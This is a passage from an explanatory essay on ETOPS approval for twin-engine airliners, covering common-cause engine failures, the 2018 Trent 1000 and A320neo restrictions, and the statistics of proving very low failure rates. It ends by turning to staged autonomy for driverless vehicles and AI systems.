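In 2010, contaminated fuel caused the pilots of Cathay Pacific Flight 780, an A330, to lose control of both engines' thrust. The airplane had refueled in Surabaya, Indonesia, where salt water had got into the airport's fuel pipes during construction work. Hong Kong's investigators found that the salt water had damaged the airport's filters, which contained a water-absorbing polymer, and that tiny spheres of the polymer had entered the airplane's tanks. The spheres jammed the valves that control how much fuel each engine receives. As the airplane neared Hong Kong, one engine was stuck at very low power and the other at about 74% of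 its maximum fan speed. The pilots couldn't slow down properly and landed at 231 knots. Everyone survived, although dozens of passengers were hurt in the evacuation.

The material that blocked the engines came from filters meant to protect the fuel. Because the fault lay with the airport's fuel supply, an airline with excellent maintenance could have had the same emergency, and a four-engine airplane would have taken on the same fuel.

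The Titan Airways case of February 2020 began with another calculation error. Mechanics were treating an A321's fuel with a biocide to kill microbes that can grow in the tanks. The manual gave the dose in parts per million, and according to the AAIB, the mechanics put in about 38 times the recommended amount. After the airplane took off from Gatwick for Stansted, both engines malfunctioned, and the crew returned within minutes. Residue from the biocide had interfered with the engines' fuel controls. A year earlier, both engines of a Jetstar 787 approaching Osaka had briefly dropped below idle after mechanics treated its fuel with the same product.

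Neither the Titan flight nor the Cathay flight depended on a long diversion limit. By rough measurement, Cathay's route from Surabaya to Hong Kong is never more than about 400 nautical miles from a large airport. The British Airways flight was mostly over land, and its engines lost power close to the runway. Leaving aside the Delta and Jetstar flights, Air Transat's is the only one described so far that was clearly on an ETOPS route. The Eastern airplane was the only one with more than two engines.

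The shutdown rate doesn't include some of these events. The British Airways and Cathay engines kept running, but with too little thrust or with thrust the pilots didn't want, so neither flight had an in-flight shutdown under the FAA's definition. A fleet could have no shutdowns in a year and still lose an airplane this way.

### What officials have said about Air India 171

On 12 June 2025, an Air India Boeing 787 crashed shortly after taking off from Ahmedabad for London, killing 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. India's preliminary report, released the following month, found that the fuel switches for both engines had moved from "run" to "cutoff" seconds after takeoff, which starved the engines of fuel, but it did not establish why the switches moved. On the cockpit recording, one pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other said he hadn't. Investigators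 did not identify which pilot said what, according to Hindustan Times' *Investigation into Air India crash that killed 260 in final stage* (2026).

In July 2026 the government told Parliament that investigators had found nothing abnormal in the switches' locking mechanism. Investigators were still having the thrust control module examined at the manufacturer's Seattle facility, the news agency IANS reported in *Air India Crash* (2026). On 18 November the government told the Supreme Court that the investigation was nearly complete. Eastern Eye reported in *Pilots' body says Air India crash jet suffered electrical failure in 2022* (2026) that the final report still had no date.

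The airplane was still close to the airport it had left, so the length of its diversion limit made no difference.

### Which defences exist, and what they miss

The defences against shared causes are more varied than the limit on shutdowns, and several of them are outside the ETOPS rules.

| Shared cause | Main defence | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| The same maintenance error on each engine | A different technician for each engine, or a second qualified person to supervise, followed by a test | Both people may follow the same wrong instructions or fit parts from the same faulty batch |
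| Too little fuel loaded | Working gauges, a separate calculation and a low-fuel alert | The second calculation may repeat the first one's mistake, and some older types don't need the alert |
| A leak that drains both sides | A low-fuel alert and a check for leaks before opening the crossfeed | The crew may not believe the readings |
| Ice in the fuel | A redesigned heat exchanger and tests in cold conditions | Designers can't test for a combination of conditions that they haven't thought of |
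| Contaminated fuel | Filters, samples and careful cleaning of airport pipes after construction | Both engines usually get fuel from the same supplier |
| Too much biocide | A separate calculation of the dose, and the withdrawal of the product from aviation use | Mechanics may still treat both sides with the wrong amount of another additive |

In the United States, a three-engine airplane like Eastern's would be exempt from the ETOPS maintenance program today. The exemption makes sense for unrelated failures, where a third engine helps a great deal, but much less sense for an error that mechanics can repeat on all three engines.

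A second person helps only if that person could notice what the first one missed. Air Canada's repeat measurement used the same conversion factor, so it added little as a check. Someone who had compared the number of liters with what a flight to Edmonton normally needs might have spotted the problem immediately. For the same reason, a mechanic who checks a biocide dose should start again from the manual instead of rechecking a colleague's arithmetic.

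Extra engines help little against hazards in the air, which can stop every engine at once. Volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 near Java in 1982 and of a KLM 747 over Alaska in 1989. Both crews restarted their engines after leaving the ash. In January 2009, a flock of geese disabled both engines of a US Airways A320 just after it took off from New York, and the pilots landed on the Hudson River. Airlines can plan routes around reported ash, and airports can keep birds away from runways, but these precautions are largely unrelated to the shutdown rate.

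Airlines can also make the two engines less alike. If they stagger maintenance, a mistake made during one visit is less likely to reach both engines before someone notices it. They can also avoid pairing similarly worn engines. Regulators used this measure, among others, when parts of the Rolls-Royce Trent 1000 on some 787s began to wear out early. But the engines still share a design, a crew and usually a fuel supply, so these steps can't make them fully independent.

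## How is approval cut back when reliability falls?

In April 2018 the FAA cut the diversion limit from 330 minutes to 140 for about a quarter of the world's Boeing 787s, all with Rolls-Royce Trent 1000 engines. Rolls-Royce had found that if one engine stopped over the ocean, running the other at high thrust for hours could damage it.

The order covered 11 engine models, together called Package C. The FAA's first directive, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018), took effect on 17 April and gave airlines three days to change their flight manuals. Nine days later the FAA replaced it with a corrected version, which confirms the 140-minute limit. The old figure of 330 minutes comes from the 787's 2014 approval and from press reports such as AIN's *FAA To Lower ETOPS Limits on Some Rolls-powered 787s* (2018).

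Few airlines had permission to use all 330 minutes, and an airline with 180-minute approval lost only 40 minutes. That still closed some routes. At 400 knots on one engine, a 140-minute limit keeps an airplane within 933 nautical miles of an airport, but the midpoint between San Francisco and Honolulu is 1,040 nautical miles from either end.

### How the first failure endangered the second engine

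The fault was in the intermediate-pressure compressor, a set of spinning discs with small titanium blades that squeeze the air on its way to the combustion chamber. In its directive, the FAA described how a single shutdown could lead to a second:

1. One engine stops in cruise, and the crew normally raises the other to maximum continuous thrust.
2. At high thrust, in certain temperatures and at certain altitudes, the airflow makes the second-stage compressor blades vibrate at their natural frequency.
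3. The vibration causes fatigue damage, which builds up the longer it continues.
4. A blade breaks and the surviving engine stops. This is more likely if the blade was already cracked.

The simple formula for losing both engines assumes independent failures, but with the Trent, the first failure made the second more likely. The European formula partly allows for this by using a higher shutdown rate at maximum continuous power. The FAA said only that a diversion would "significantly increase" the likelihood of a second failure, so it isn't clear how far the Trent's added risk exceeded that allowance.

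An ordinary shutdown rate would have given poor warning of this danger, because engines rarely power an airplane alone for hours and most of the hours in the average come from easier conditions. The FAA acted on a report from the manufacturer about how the blades behaved, and neither directive cited a shutdown rate.

Shortening the diversion reduced the time the surviving engine spent at high thrust. If that engine had been equally likely to fail in every minute, going from 330 minutes to 140 would have cut the chance of a second failure by 58%. But fatigue makes the later minutes more dangerous, and if the risk per minute rose in proportion to the time already spent at high thrust, the same change would have cut the chance by 82%. Both percentages are illustrations, since the FAA did not publish the calculation behind the 140 minutes.

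The shorter limit also came with restrictions on weight, temperature and altitude. If one engine fails, a heavier airplane needs more thrust from the other, and ice adds to the load. A 787-9 with the Trent 1000-J2, for example, could weigh up to 528,900 pounds at the start of the ETOPS part of its route if the air was no warmer than standard and no icing was forecast. The maximum weight fell to 372,500 pounds if the air was 25°C warmer than standard and icing was forecast. The FAA banned ETOPS flights in still warmer air. It also banned them in any weather for airplanes whose engines used any of three thrust ratings.

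### Inspecting the engine that kept running

The European regulator concentrated on finding cracks. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2018-0084R1* (2018) required an engine whose second-stage blades had made 300 flights or more to be inspected before its next ETOPS flight, unless it had passed an inspection within the last 80 flights. Engines on other routes could usually wait up to 50 days. Mechanics then had to repeat the inspection at least every 80 flights, and on engines used for ETOPS they also had to check the blades' rear faces.

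If an airplane flew for more than 30 minutes below 25,000 feet with one engine stopped or at reduced power, EASA also required mechanics to inspect the other engine before the airplane flew again. The airline had to remove any cracked engine, but it could first make up to three flights without passengers to reach a repair base, staying within the ordinary 60 minutes of an airport.

Passing an inspection did not restore the longer limit. By June 2018 Rolls-Royce had delivered 380 Package C engines, and most had passed, according to AIN's *Rolls-Royce Finds New Trent 1000 Durability Issues* (2018). Even an engine without cracks had blades that could vibrate at high thrust, so a clean inspection was good evidence that the engine was currently undamaged, but not that it would survive a long diversion.

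### What it cost the airlines

The FAA estimated that its directive would cost American operators $1,190, or $85 for each of 14 airplanes. The estimate covered an hour's work on each flight manual, but not the cost of longer routes, lighter loads or repairs.

Most of the affected airplanes belonged to airlines outside the United States, where regulators normally adopt safety directives from the country that approved the design. British Airways had to reroute some transatlantic flights, according to ch-aviation's *FAA further limits Trent 1000 ETOPS*. Other Trent problems had already left airlines short of engines. Creedy (2017), in *EASA orders airlines to 'de-pair' some Rolls-Royce 787 engines*, reported that Air New Zealand grounded three 787s in December 2017 and chartered airplanes for Christmas after turbine-blade failures forced two flights to turn back. That fault was corrosion in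 a different part of the engine, and EASA ordered airlines not to put two affected engines on the same airplane.

In January 2019 the FAA found a less severe form of the same vibration in the older Package B engines. It imposed ETOPS limits on 787-8s with those engines too, although no American airline was flying such airplanes. An airplane with one Package B engine and one of another version was subject to the limits for both, according to the Federal Register (2019).

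### Earning the limit back

Rolls-Royce began testing a redesigned blade in June 2018. It aimed to have the first parts ready late that year instead of in 2019. It also expanded its repair capacity, with Singapore, Heathrow and Derby as the main sites (Rolls-Royce, 2018). The FAA and EASA certified the blade, and fitting instructions went to airlines in December, according to Rolls-Royce's *Trent 1000 new Package C blade certified*. The first modified engines were back in service by March 2019.

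Airlines could recover part of the limit before they had new blades. Rolls-Royce's *Trent 1000 Package C ETOPS improvement*, which gives the manufacturer's account of the FAA's decision, reports that the FAA notified Boeing in October 2019, about 18 months after the cut, that all Package C operators could go to 180 minutes. It also reports that engines with the redesigned blades could return to the full 330. The repair therefore worked much like an item in a CMP document, because an airplane regained its permission when mechanics changed the part that had caused the problem, without its airline first having to build up a new service record at 140 minutes.

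That same month, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2019-0248* (2019) confirmed that engines with the new blades no longer needed repeated inspections. For engines still using the old blades, it added an inspection after any loss of cabin pressure, which also forces an airplane down to lower altitudes. It relaxed another rule, giving airlines up to five flights to inspect the surviving engine after an engine failure. Some Trent 1000 models still needed repeated blade inspections in September 2021, according to the FAA (2021).

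Rolls-Royce later announced that Trent durability problems were no longer keeping any 787s on the ground. In *Rolls-Royce's Trent 1000 durability improvement explained*, the company attributes the disruption to three simultaneous faults: turbine corrosion, early wear in the high-pressure turbine and the compressor vibration.

In June 2025 Rolls-Royce launched an engine upgrade with better-cooled turbine blades, according to Creamer Media's *Rolls-Royce launches upgrades that significantly increase Trent 1000 engine reliability* (2025). Aviation Week's *Rolls-Royce Trent Upgrade Certified For Boeing 787* describes the upgrade as the first part of a package meant to double the time an engine can fly before it comes off for overhaul. But cracks have also appeared in a seal at the front of the compressor on some engines. EASA warned in *AD 2026-0143* (2026) that these cracks could spread to a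 disc, which might burst and damage the airplane. The seal fault is separate from the 2018 vibration, and fixing the vibration did not prevent it.

### The A320neo order of February 2018

Two months before the Trent restriction, EASA banned ETOPS flights by some Airbus A320neos with Pratt & Whitney geared turbofans. Pratt had changed a seal in the high-pressure compressor in mid-2017 to make it last longer. Engines with the change entered service that December, and by 9 February they had been involved in a total of four in-flight shutdowns and rejected takeoffs, according to AIN's *Pratt Tackling New GTF Problem On A320neos* (2018).

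Investigators did not yet know the root cause, but the affected engines all had serial numbers from P770450 onward. EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2018-0041-E* (2018) required airlines to stop ETOPS within one flight on any airplane with at least one of these engines. If an airplane had two, the airline had to replace one within three flights or ground the airplane. The FAA published its own directive six days later.

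Pratt counted 43 affected engines on 32 airplanes, 11 of which had two affected engines. The other 81 Pratt-powered A320neos in service could keep flying as before. Separating the pairs made the new fault much less likely to stop both engines on one flight, but didn't make any affected engine less likely to stop. Airlines that swapped engines between airplanes instead of taking the suspect ones out of service would put affected engines on up to 11 more airplanes, all of which would lose ETOPS.

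The world-fleet shutdown rate could have hidden this problem, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose all 43 engines had flown since 1 December at 3,000 hours a year, which overstates their experience. They would have accumulated about 25,000 engine-hours, so two shutdowns would give a rate of 0.08 per 1,000 engine-hours, four times the maximum for 180-minute approval. If the whole fleet averaged 60 airplanes over the previous year, it would have accumulated 360,000 engine-hours, and the same two shutdowns would add less than 0.006 to its rate. Engineers could see the problem sooner by looking for what the failed engines had in common.

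Regulators have also ordered airlines not to pair Trent engines with suspect pumps on the same aircraft, a rule covering older 777s and A330s, according to Aero Corner's *The FAA and EASA Order Airlines to Split Up Trent Engines*. This remedy works when only some engines have the fault. It would have done little about the 2018 vibration, because every Package C engine had the vulnerable blades until Rolls-Royce replaced them.

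### When only one airline has a problem

If one airline's engines shut down unusually often while the same engines run well elsewhere, the cause is more likely to be that airline's maintenance or operations. The FAA can then act on the airline's operational approval without changing the type design approval. A high shutdown rate obliges the airline to review its operations, but the FAA says it will not revoke an approval for that reason alone. It looks for a systemic cause, such as poor training or a faulty procedure that could affect both engines.

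This is partly for fairness, since a small airline can exceed its threshold through bad luck, and partly for safety. If an airline would automatically lose its ocean routes after one more shutdown, even a precautionary one, a crew might hesitate to stop an engine that needed stopping, and managers might look for ways to classify the shutdown as something else.

The drawback is that the FAA's inspectors have to use judgment, and an airline can argue that each shutdown was a separate accident. Eastern Air Lines had treated earlier cases of missing oil seals too much as separate accidents before three engines failed on one flight in 1983. A low shutdown rate should not protect an airline in a case like Eastern's either. If an inspector finds mechanics making a mistake they could repeat on every engine, there is no reason to wait for enough shutdowns to cross the threshold.

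### Did the restrictions come before harm?

In both cases, regulators imposed the restrictions after several single-engine failures, but they did not report that any airplane had lost both engines, which was the accident they feared.

In November 2016 a Trent engine failed on a Scoot 787 flying from Sydney, and Singapore's investigators recommended that Rolls-Royce review the design of the compressor blades, Flight International reported. Rolls-Royce told airlines to inspect the blades in August 2017, and EASA made inspections compulsory that December. The FAA did not shorten the diversion limit until 17 months after the Scoot failure.

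Part of that delay is understandable. Until Rolls-Royce identified the vibration at high thrust, the blade cracking seemed controllable through inspections, and the FAA said Rolls-Royce had found the cause only "recently". Yet EASA restricted the A320neo before anyone knew the cause. It could do so with less disruption because the suspect engines were on only 32 airplanes, EASA could identify them by serial number, and most A320neos don't depend on long ocean routes. Package C engines powered about 170 long-range airplanes. Regulators could have shortened those airplanes' limit as a precaution in 2017, but they would have disrupted many more flights on weaker evidence.

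The fact that no double failure occurred before April 2018 doesn't show that waiting was safe. Suppose the surviving engine had a 1% chance of failing during a long diversion, which would be far too high for an airliner. If ten crews each made such a diversion, there would still be about a 90% chance that all of them landed safely.

Once the FAA understood the danger, it used its emergency power to skip the usual proposal and comment period, and invited comments afterwards. Acting this quickly led to some errors, and Boeing found that some of the first weight limits needed correcting. For several 787-8 models, the FAA lowered the highest permitted weight at the ETOPS entry point from 525,100 pounds to 502,500. It judged the first version safe enough to use in the meantime, so airlines flew under a shorter ETOPS limit while Boeing and the FAA worked out the details.

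## What can limited flying prove about rare failures?

Engine shutdowns are common enough for airlines to count them and calculate a rate. Twins so rarely lose both engines for unrelated reasons that regulators have to infer the rate of these double failures from a model. ETOPS approval exists to prevent fatal accidents, but a new airplane would have to fly for years before anyone could measure its accident rate, and the regulator must decide long before then.

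### Five shutdowns

Suppose a fleet has had five shutdowns in 250,000 engine-hours, the amount of experience the FAA normally asks for. Its measured rate is 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours, which is the limit for 180-minute approval. But the number of shutdowns depends partly on luck. If shutdowns happen independently and at a constant underlying rate, their number follows the *Poisson distribution*, the standard formula for counts of rare events. The 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate is then about 0.0065 to 0.047 per 1,000 engine-hours.

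If the true shutdown rate were at the top of that range, the fleet would be expected to have nearly 12 shutdowns, with only a 2.5% chance of five or fewer. At the bottom, it would be expected to have between one and two, with a 2.5% chance of five or more.

The uncertainty grows when engineers use the rate to estimate the chance of a double failure, because the model squares the rate. For an eight-hour flight with a 180-minute diversion, a rate of 0.0065 implies about 0.2 double failures per 100 million flights, and 0.047 implies about 10. Even if the model is correct, the five shutdowns are compatible with double-failure risks that differ by a factor of about 50.

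A pass mark of five shutdowns would therefore let some bad fleets through and reject some good ones:

| Underlying rate per 1,000 engine-hours | Average number of shutdowns in 250,000 engine-hours | Chance of five or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.5 | 96% |
| 0.02 | 5 | 62% |
| 0.03 | 7.5 | 24% |
| 0.04 | 10 | 7% |

The FAA could instead demand 95% confidence that the underlying rate is below 0.02. A fleet could then have at most one shutdown in its 250,000 engine-hours. Even engines with half the permitted rate would meet that limit only 29% of the time, so the stricter test would reject most of the engines it was meant to approve. More flying would narrow the uncertainty, but slowly. Twenty shutdowns in a million engine-hours also give a rate of 0.02, with an interval of 0.012 to 0.031.

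The FAA accepts the measured shutdown rate and relies on its review of causes to find problems the rate doesn't show. In its 2007 rule, the FAA also said it might accept a fleet slightly above the limit if the fleet's small size explained the excess. European regulators had worried that one early shutdown could put a new airplane over the world-fleet limit. The FAA answered that the limit doesn't apply to an early ETOPS airplane until its fleet has accumulated 250,000 engine-hours.

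### No shutdowns

A fleet with no shutdowns has a measured rate of zero, but nobody believes that its engines will never stop. A more useful question is how high the underlying rate could be without making the clean record surprising. If the rate is *r* per hour, the chance of no failures in *n* hours is *e*^(−*rn*). Setting that chance at 5% gives

*e*^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *rn* = 2.996, or about 3.

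Under the *rule of three*, *n* hours without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n* per hour. To show that a shutdown rate is below 0.01 per 1,000 engine-hours, or one in 100,000, engines must run for a total of 300,000 hours without a shutdown. If there is one shutdown, the requirement rises to about 474,000 hours.

The table applies the rule to the amounts of experience that regulators have accepted for new airplanes, assuming that no engine stopped.

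| Experience without a shutdown | Engine-hours | 95% confidence that the rate is below |
|---|---|---|
| The first 777 test program | 6,000 | 0.5 per 1,000 |
| Appendix K's middle route | 15,000 | 0.2 |
| Europe's minimum for two of the 777's engine types | 20,000 | 0.15 |
| Europe's minimum for the GE90 | 50,000 | 0.06 |

Even a perfect record at the GE90's 50,000 hours would leave open a rate three times the 180-minute limit.

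Accident rates are much harder to demonstrate by flying. EASA's guidance puts the fatal accident rate from all causes at about 0.3 per million flying hours. Showing that a new type does no worse would take 10 million hours without a fatal accident, and the 777 had flown about 3,000 hours when the FAA approved it. EASA's target for independent double failures beyond 180 minutes is one in a billion per hour, which would take 3 billion hours to demonstrate directly. The whole 787 fleet, at 2,100 six-hour flights a day, would need about 650 years to fly that long.

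The clean ETOPS record has the same limitation. Suppose airlines have made 10 million ETOPS flights without losing an airplane to two unrelated engine failures. The rule of three puts that risk below 30 per 100 million flights. For a 180-minute diversion, the model estimates the risk at 1.9 per 100 million flights with a shutdown rate of 0.02, and about 0.5 with a rate of 0.01. That record would fit both estimates, but it would also fit a risk 15 times the higher one.

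### One shutdown in a ten-airplane fleet

The FAA gives an example of how one engine shutdown can affect an airline with a small fleet. Ten twins that each fly 10 hours a day accumulate 73,000 engine-hours a year. One shutdown in that time gives a rate of 0.014 per 1,000 engine-hours, above a limit of 0.01. Because the rate is a 12-month average, the airline stays above the limit for a year even if no other engine shuts down.

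If this airline's engines had an underlying rate of exactly 0.01, it would have at least one shutdown, and so exceed the limit, in 52% of years. At half that rate, it would still exceed the limit in 31% of years. The airline would also learn little from a year without a shutdown, because the underlying rate could still be as high as 0.041.

According to the FAA, a high shutdown rate may mean that the manufacturer hasn't issued a remedy, that the airline hasn't applied one, that the airline's own practices are causing shutdowns, or that the airline was just unlucky. One shutdown isn't enough to tell which, so the FAA looks at causes before it acts. Airlines and manufacturers still feared that regulators would judge them by the rate alone, and many of their comments on the 2003 proposal tried to reduce what counted toward it.

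### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

Computer scientists faced the same problem when airliners began to depend on software. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years, but one failure is still too few for a good estimate.

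The target of one failure per billion hours is reasonable. According to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with that failure rate has about a 10% chance of at least one failure over 30 years. An airliner has many critical systems, so the allowed failure rate for each one has to be low.

Finding and fixing faults tends to improve reliability more slowly as testing goes on. Littlewood and Strigini describe tests of a command and control system in which engineers fixed a fault after each failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated time between failures less than quadrupled. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so the remaining ones are harder to find, and fixing them prevents fewer failures. In some large systems,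 about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Butler and Finelli extended the trend from another experiment, in which one program's failure rate had fallen steeply as programmers removed six faults. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target once they removed the 23rd fault, but finding that fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

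They allow an exception for systems that have to act only rarely and can be tested quickly. At ten tests a second, a system that acts once a month could reach the same target in about 16 days. Flight-control software acts many times a second in ordinary service, so engineers can't speed up its testing this way. An airliner's APU seldom has to start in an emergency, but it needs about two hours in cold air before each realistic test, so it can't be tested quickly either.

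Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the rule of three to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans die in crashes at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven, so self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no worse than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that the cars were 20% better than human drivers would take billions of miles. These figures assume that engineers don't change the cars in the meantime. The same arithmetic applies to an AI agent's operating hours.

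Littlewood and Strigini point out that engineers might achieve such reliability without being able to know it until the product had been in use for a very long time, so none of this shows that the systems are unsafe. For airliner software, regulators responded by requiring good development practice instead of a measured failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini thought this fell far short of the assurance needed.

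### What other evidence can add

A regulator rarely starts from ignorance. *Bayesian inference* is a way to combine what someone believed beforehand, called the *prior*, with what they then observe. Littlewood and Strigini first work out what a clean record proves to an observer with almost no prior beliefs. After *t₀* hours without a failure, the chance of another *t* hours without one is

*t₀* ÷ (*t₀* + *t*).

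If the only evidence is 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours is one half, and the chance of another million is about one in 1,000. Justifying better odds requires other evidence.

Bayesian inference needs a complete prior, a probability for every possible failure rate, and evidence seldom justifies so much detail. *Conservative Bayesian inference* needs only a partial one. An assessor might be 90% confident that a system has no fault that could cause the failure in question, without specifying how high the failure rate might be if it does. The method then uses whichever complete prior consistent with that belief gives the most pessimistic answer. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a general solution for systems that act on demand.

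The table applies both their formula for this case and Littlewood and Strigini's to a system that has run for a long time without failing.

| Belief before operation | Chance of running as long again without failure | Chance of running ten times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | 50% | 9% |
| 50% that it has no dangerous fault | At least 83% | At least 60% |
| 90% that it has no dangerous fault | At least 97% | At least 93% |

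If the system will run for as long again as it already has, the most pessimistic case is a fault that had about an even chance of appearing by now. A much more frequent fault would almost certainly have appeared, and a much rarer one would do little harm over the next period. Rarer faults matter more as the future period gets longer, and the assurance in the last row falls toward 90%, the assessor's starting belief. A clean record supports a claim about a similar amount of future use. For a fleet that will eventually fly thousands of times as many hours as it has so far, nearly all the assurance comes from that starting belief.

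More cautious assumptions also require more testing. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, an assessor wants about 99% confidence that a system will handle its next 46 demands. With a conventional prior that treats every failure probability as equally likely, the assessor needs 4,602 successful tests. A conservative assessor who specifies only how much of that prior falls in each of three ranges of failure probability needs 46,861.

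One failure makes the choice of prior more important. It shows that the system isn't perfect, so the assessor can no longer rely on the table's 90% belief that it is. If the assessor had said nothing more about the other 10%, no number of later successes would restore any confidence, because the method would still allow for a system that fails nearly every time. Salako and Muhammad defend this result because it shows how little the assessor's prior evidence had established. To regain confidence after a failure, the assessor needs evidence that the system is very reliable even if it is imperfect.

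Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work which found that, after engineers correct a fault, it is more cautious to keep the failure and the earlier successes in the count and assume the correction changed nothing. Many engineers would instead start counting again from zero.

The method also assumes that every demand has the same chance of failure, whatever happened on earlier ones. Salako and Muhammad report that even small departures from this assumption can change the result significantly. Clustered failures, such as those a tank of contaminated fuel would cause, violate it.

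The prior itself may also be wrong. In workshop slides titled *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) notes that expensive analyses behind claims of extremely rare accidents are "so often wrong", and that human wickedness isn't the reason. Suppose an analysis puts a failure rate at one in a billion per hour, but there is a 1% chance that the analysis is mistaken and the rate is really one in a million. The average rate is then about 11 in a billion, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake. An independent check of the analysis's assumptions might change that average, but making the analysis more precise would barely affect it.

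### When past hours stop being good evidence

All these calculations assume that future hours will be like past ones, which may not be true. For ETOPS, the most important gap in the record is the one the Trent 1000 exposed, because engines rarely power an airplane alone for long. If five crews in 250,000 engine-hours each flew for an hour on one engine, the fleet's record would contain only five hours of single-engine flight.

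New routes create a similar gap. The FAA reported that American airlines made 1,600 flights over the four polar routes in 2004. If a particular failure never occurred on those flights, its rate could still be as high as about one in 530 flights. Airlines could fly millions more hours over the North Atlantic without learning much more about how fuel behaves in Arctic cold. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same software can be much more reliable at one site than another, and that engineers had no way to calculate its reliability in one setting from its reliability in another.

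The problem may be worse for systems that learn from data. *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018) warns that changes in the outside world may alter such systems' behavior unpredictably.

The total number of hours also doesn't show how old the engines are. If 42 twins fly 3,000 hours each in their first year, they accumulate about 250,000 engine-hours, but no engine has run for more than 3,000. A part that wears out after 10,000 hours could not have worn out yet. Ten engines running for 25,000 hours each would give the same total and might reveal the wear, but would be more likely to miss a manufacturing defect that affects only a few engines. The FAA's 12-month average excludes older hours, so it can track changes as a fleet ages, but each calculation includes fewer shutdowns.

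When a design changes, regulators have to decide how much credit to give the repair. Suppose a fleet has had 12 shutdowns in 250,000 engine-hours, and engineers have remedies for the causes of seven. If all seven remedies work, the remaining five shutdowns give a rate of 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours. If none do, the rate is 0.048. The FAA gives credit for remedies when it approves a fleet for 120 minutes. That is more reasonable for an engine than for software, because engineers can often test a stronger part on its own. Still, the Pratt & Whitney seal that led to the A320neo restrictions in 2018 had itself been redesigned to last longer. Littlewood and Strigini warn that reinforcing one part of a machine can shift the strain to another, and that a faulty correction to software can do unlimited harm.

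Selective reporting can make any record look better. If three shutdowns in ten go unreported, the measured rate falls by 30%, but the inferred risk of a double failure falls by about half. Choosing which engine to cite after seeing the results is also misleading, though less obviously. Suppose ten engine types each have an underlying rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours and 250,000 hours of service. There is a 74% chance that at least one has had two shutdowns or fewer, a measured rate of at most 0.008. A manufacturer that cited only that engine would appear to meet the strictest ETOPS standard comfortably.

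A manufacturer can also benefit by waiting for a lucky year before it applies. The FAA's reporting rules make it harder to hide shutdowns, but they don't remove this advantage, so the FAA's review needs to cover earlier shutdowns as well as those in the latest 12 months.

### When can measured parts stand in for the whole?

Nobody can directly measure a one-in-a-billion failure rate, so regulators measure how often single engines shut down and use multiplication to estimate how often both would fail. This is valid only if the failures are independent, and Butler and Finelli show how easily limited testing could seem to confirm that they are.

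In one thought experiment, separate teams write several versions of a program that check one another. Each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, two would fail together roughly once in 10 billion hours. But if shared mistakes caused a joint failure once in 10 million hours, engineers could run the system for 100 years and still have about a 92% chance of never seeing one. They might then conclude that the versions were independent and understate the risk several hundredfold. In an actual experiment with 27 versions of one program and a million test cases, joint failures were far more common than independence predicted.

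For twins, the corresponding unknown is the fraction of engine shutdowns whose cause also stops the other engine. By the rule of three, showing that this fraction is below one in 1,000 would take 3,000 shutdowns with no shared cause among them. At a rate of 0.01, the 787 fleet would have about 90 shutdowns a year, so this would take more than 30 years. At the 180-minute standard, shared causes would be a smaller danger than independent failures only if the fraction were below about one in 17,000, which would take 51,000 shutdowns to show. Separating the two risks makes the independent one measurable but leaves the shared one almost as hard to measure as the original rate.

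The method is most trustworthy when engineers can see from the design why the parts should fail independently. Butler and Finelli think it is reasonable to assume, though impossible to prove, that physical failures are independent in computers with separate housings and power supplies. They don't accept that assumption for design mistakes. *Design for Validation*, by Johnson and Butler, recommends keeping the number of interacting components small and their interactions simple enough to model. The record for each part also has to come from conditions like those in which it will matter.

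Two engines on separate wings meet much of this standard for ordinary wear, but not for shared causes such as bad fuel. The shutdown rate is therefore good evidence for the FAA's narrower claim that unrelated engine failures are a small part of the danger on a long flight, but it can't show that a twin will lose both engines only once in a billion hours.

A regulator can also refuse to accept any claim that failures will be very rare. Littlewood and Strigini describe guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry under which nobody could claim that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good its record. A plant that needed a lower risk also had to have a separate safety mechanism.

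## Where are AI systems already given autonomy in steps?

Driverless cars in California and an AI system that renews prescriptions in Utah get permissions in stages, with less human supervision at each stage. Aviation regulators are deciding how far automation can replace a pilot's attention. Developers and users of AI agents, which use software tools to carry out long tasks, mostly decide for themselves how much supervision to give up.

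### Driverless vehicles in California

A company that wants to run driverless vehicles in California first tests them with a safety driver, then without one, and only then applies to deploy them commercially. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 and is phasing them in. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must complete 50,000 miles at each testing stage for light vehicles, or 500,000 for heavy ones. A company therefore needs a million test miles before it can deploy heavy trucks, and up to 400,000 of them can come from other jurisdictions, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*.

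Fifty thousand miles is about what four American motorists drive in a year. That is enough to reveal a car that often stalls in traffic, but it is too short to measure the risk of death, because human drivers average only about 0.0005 fatal crashes over that distance.

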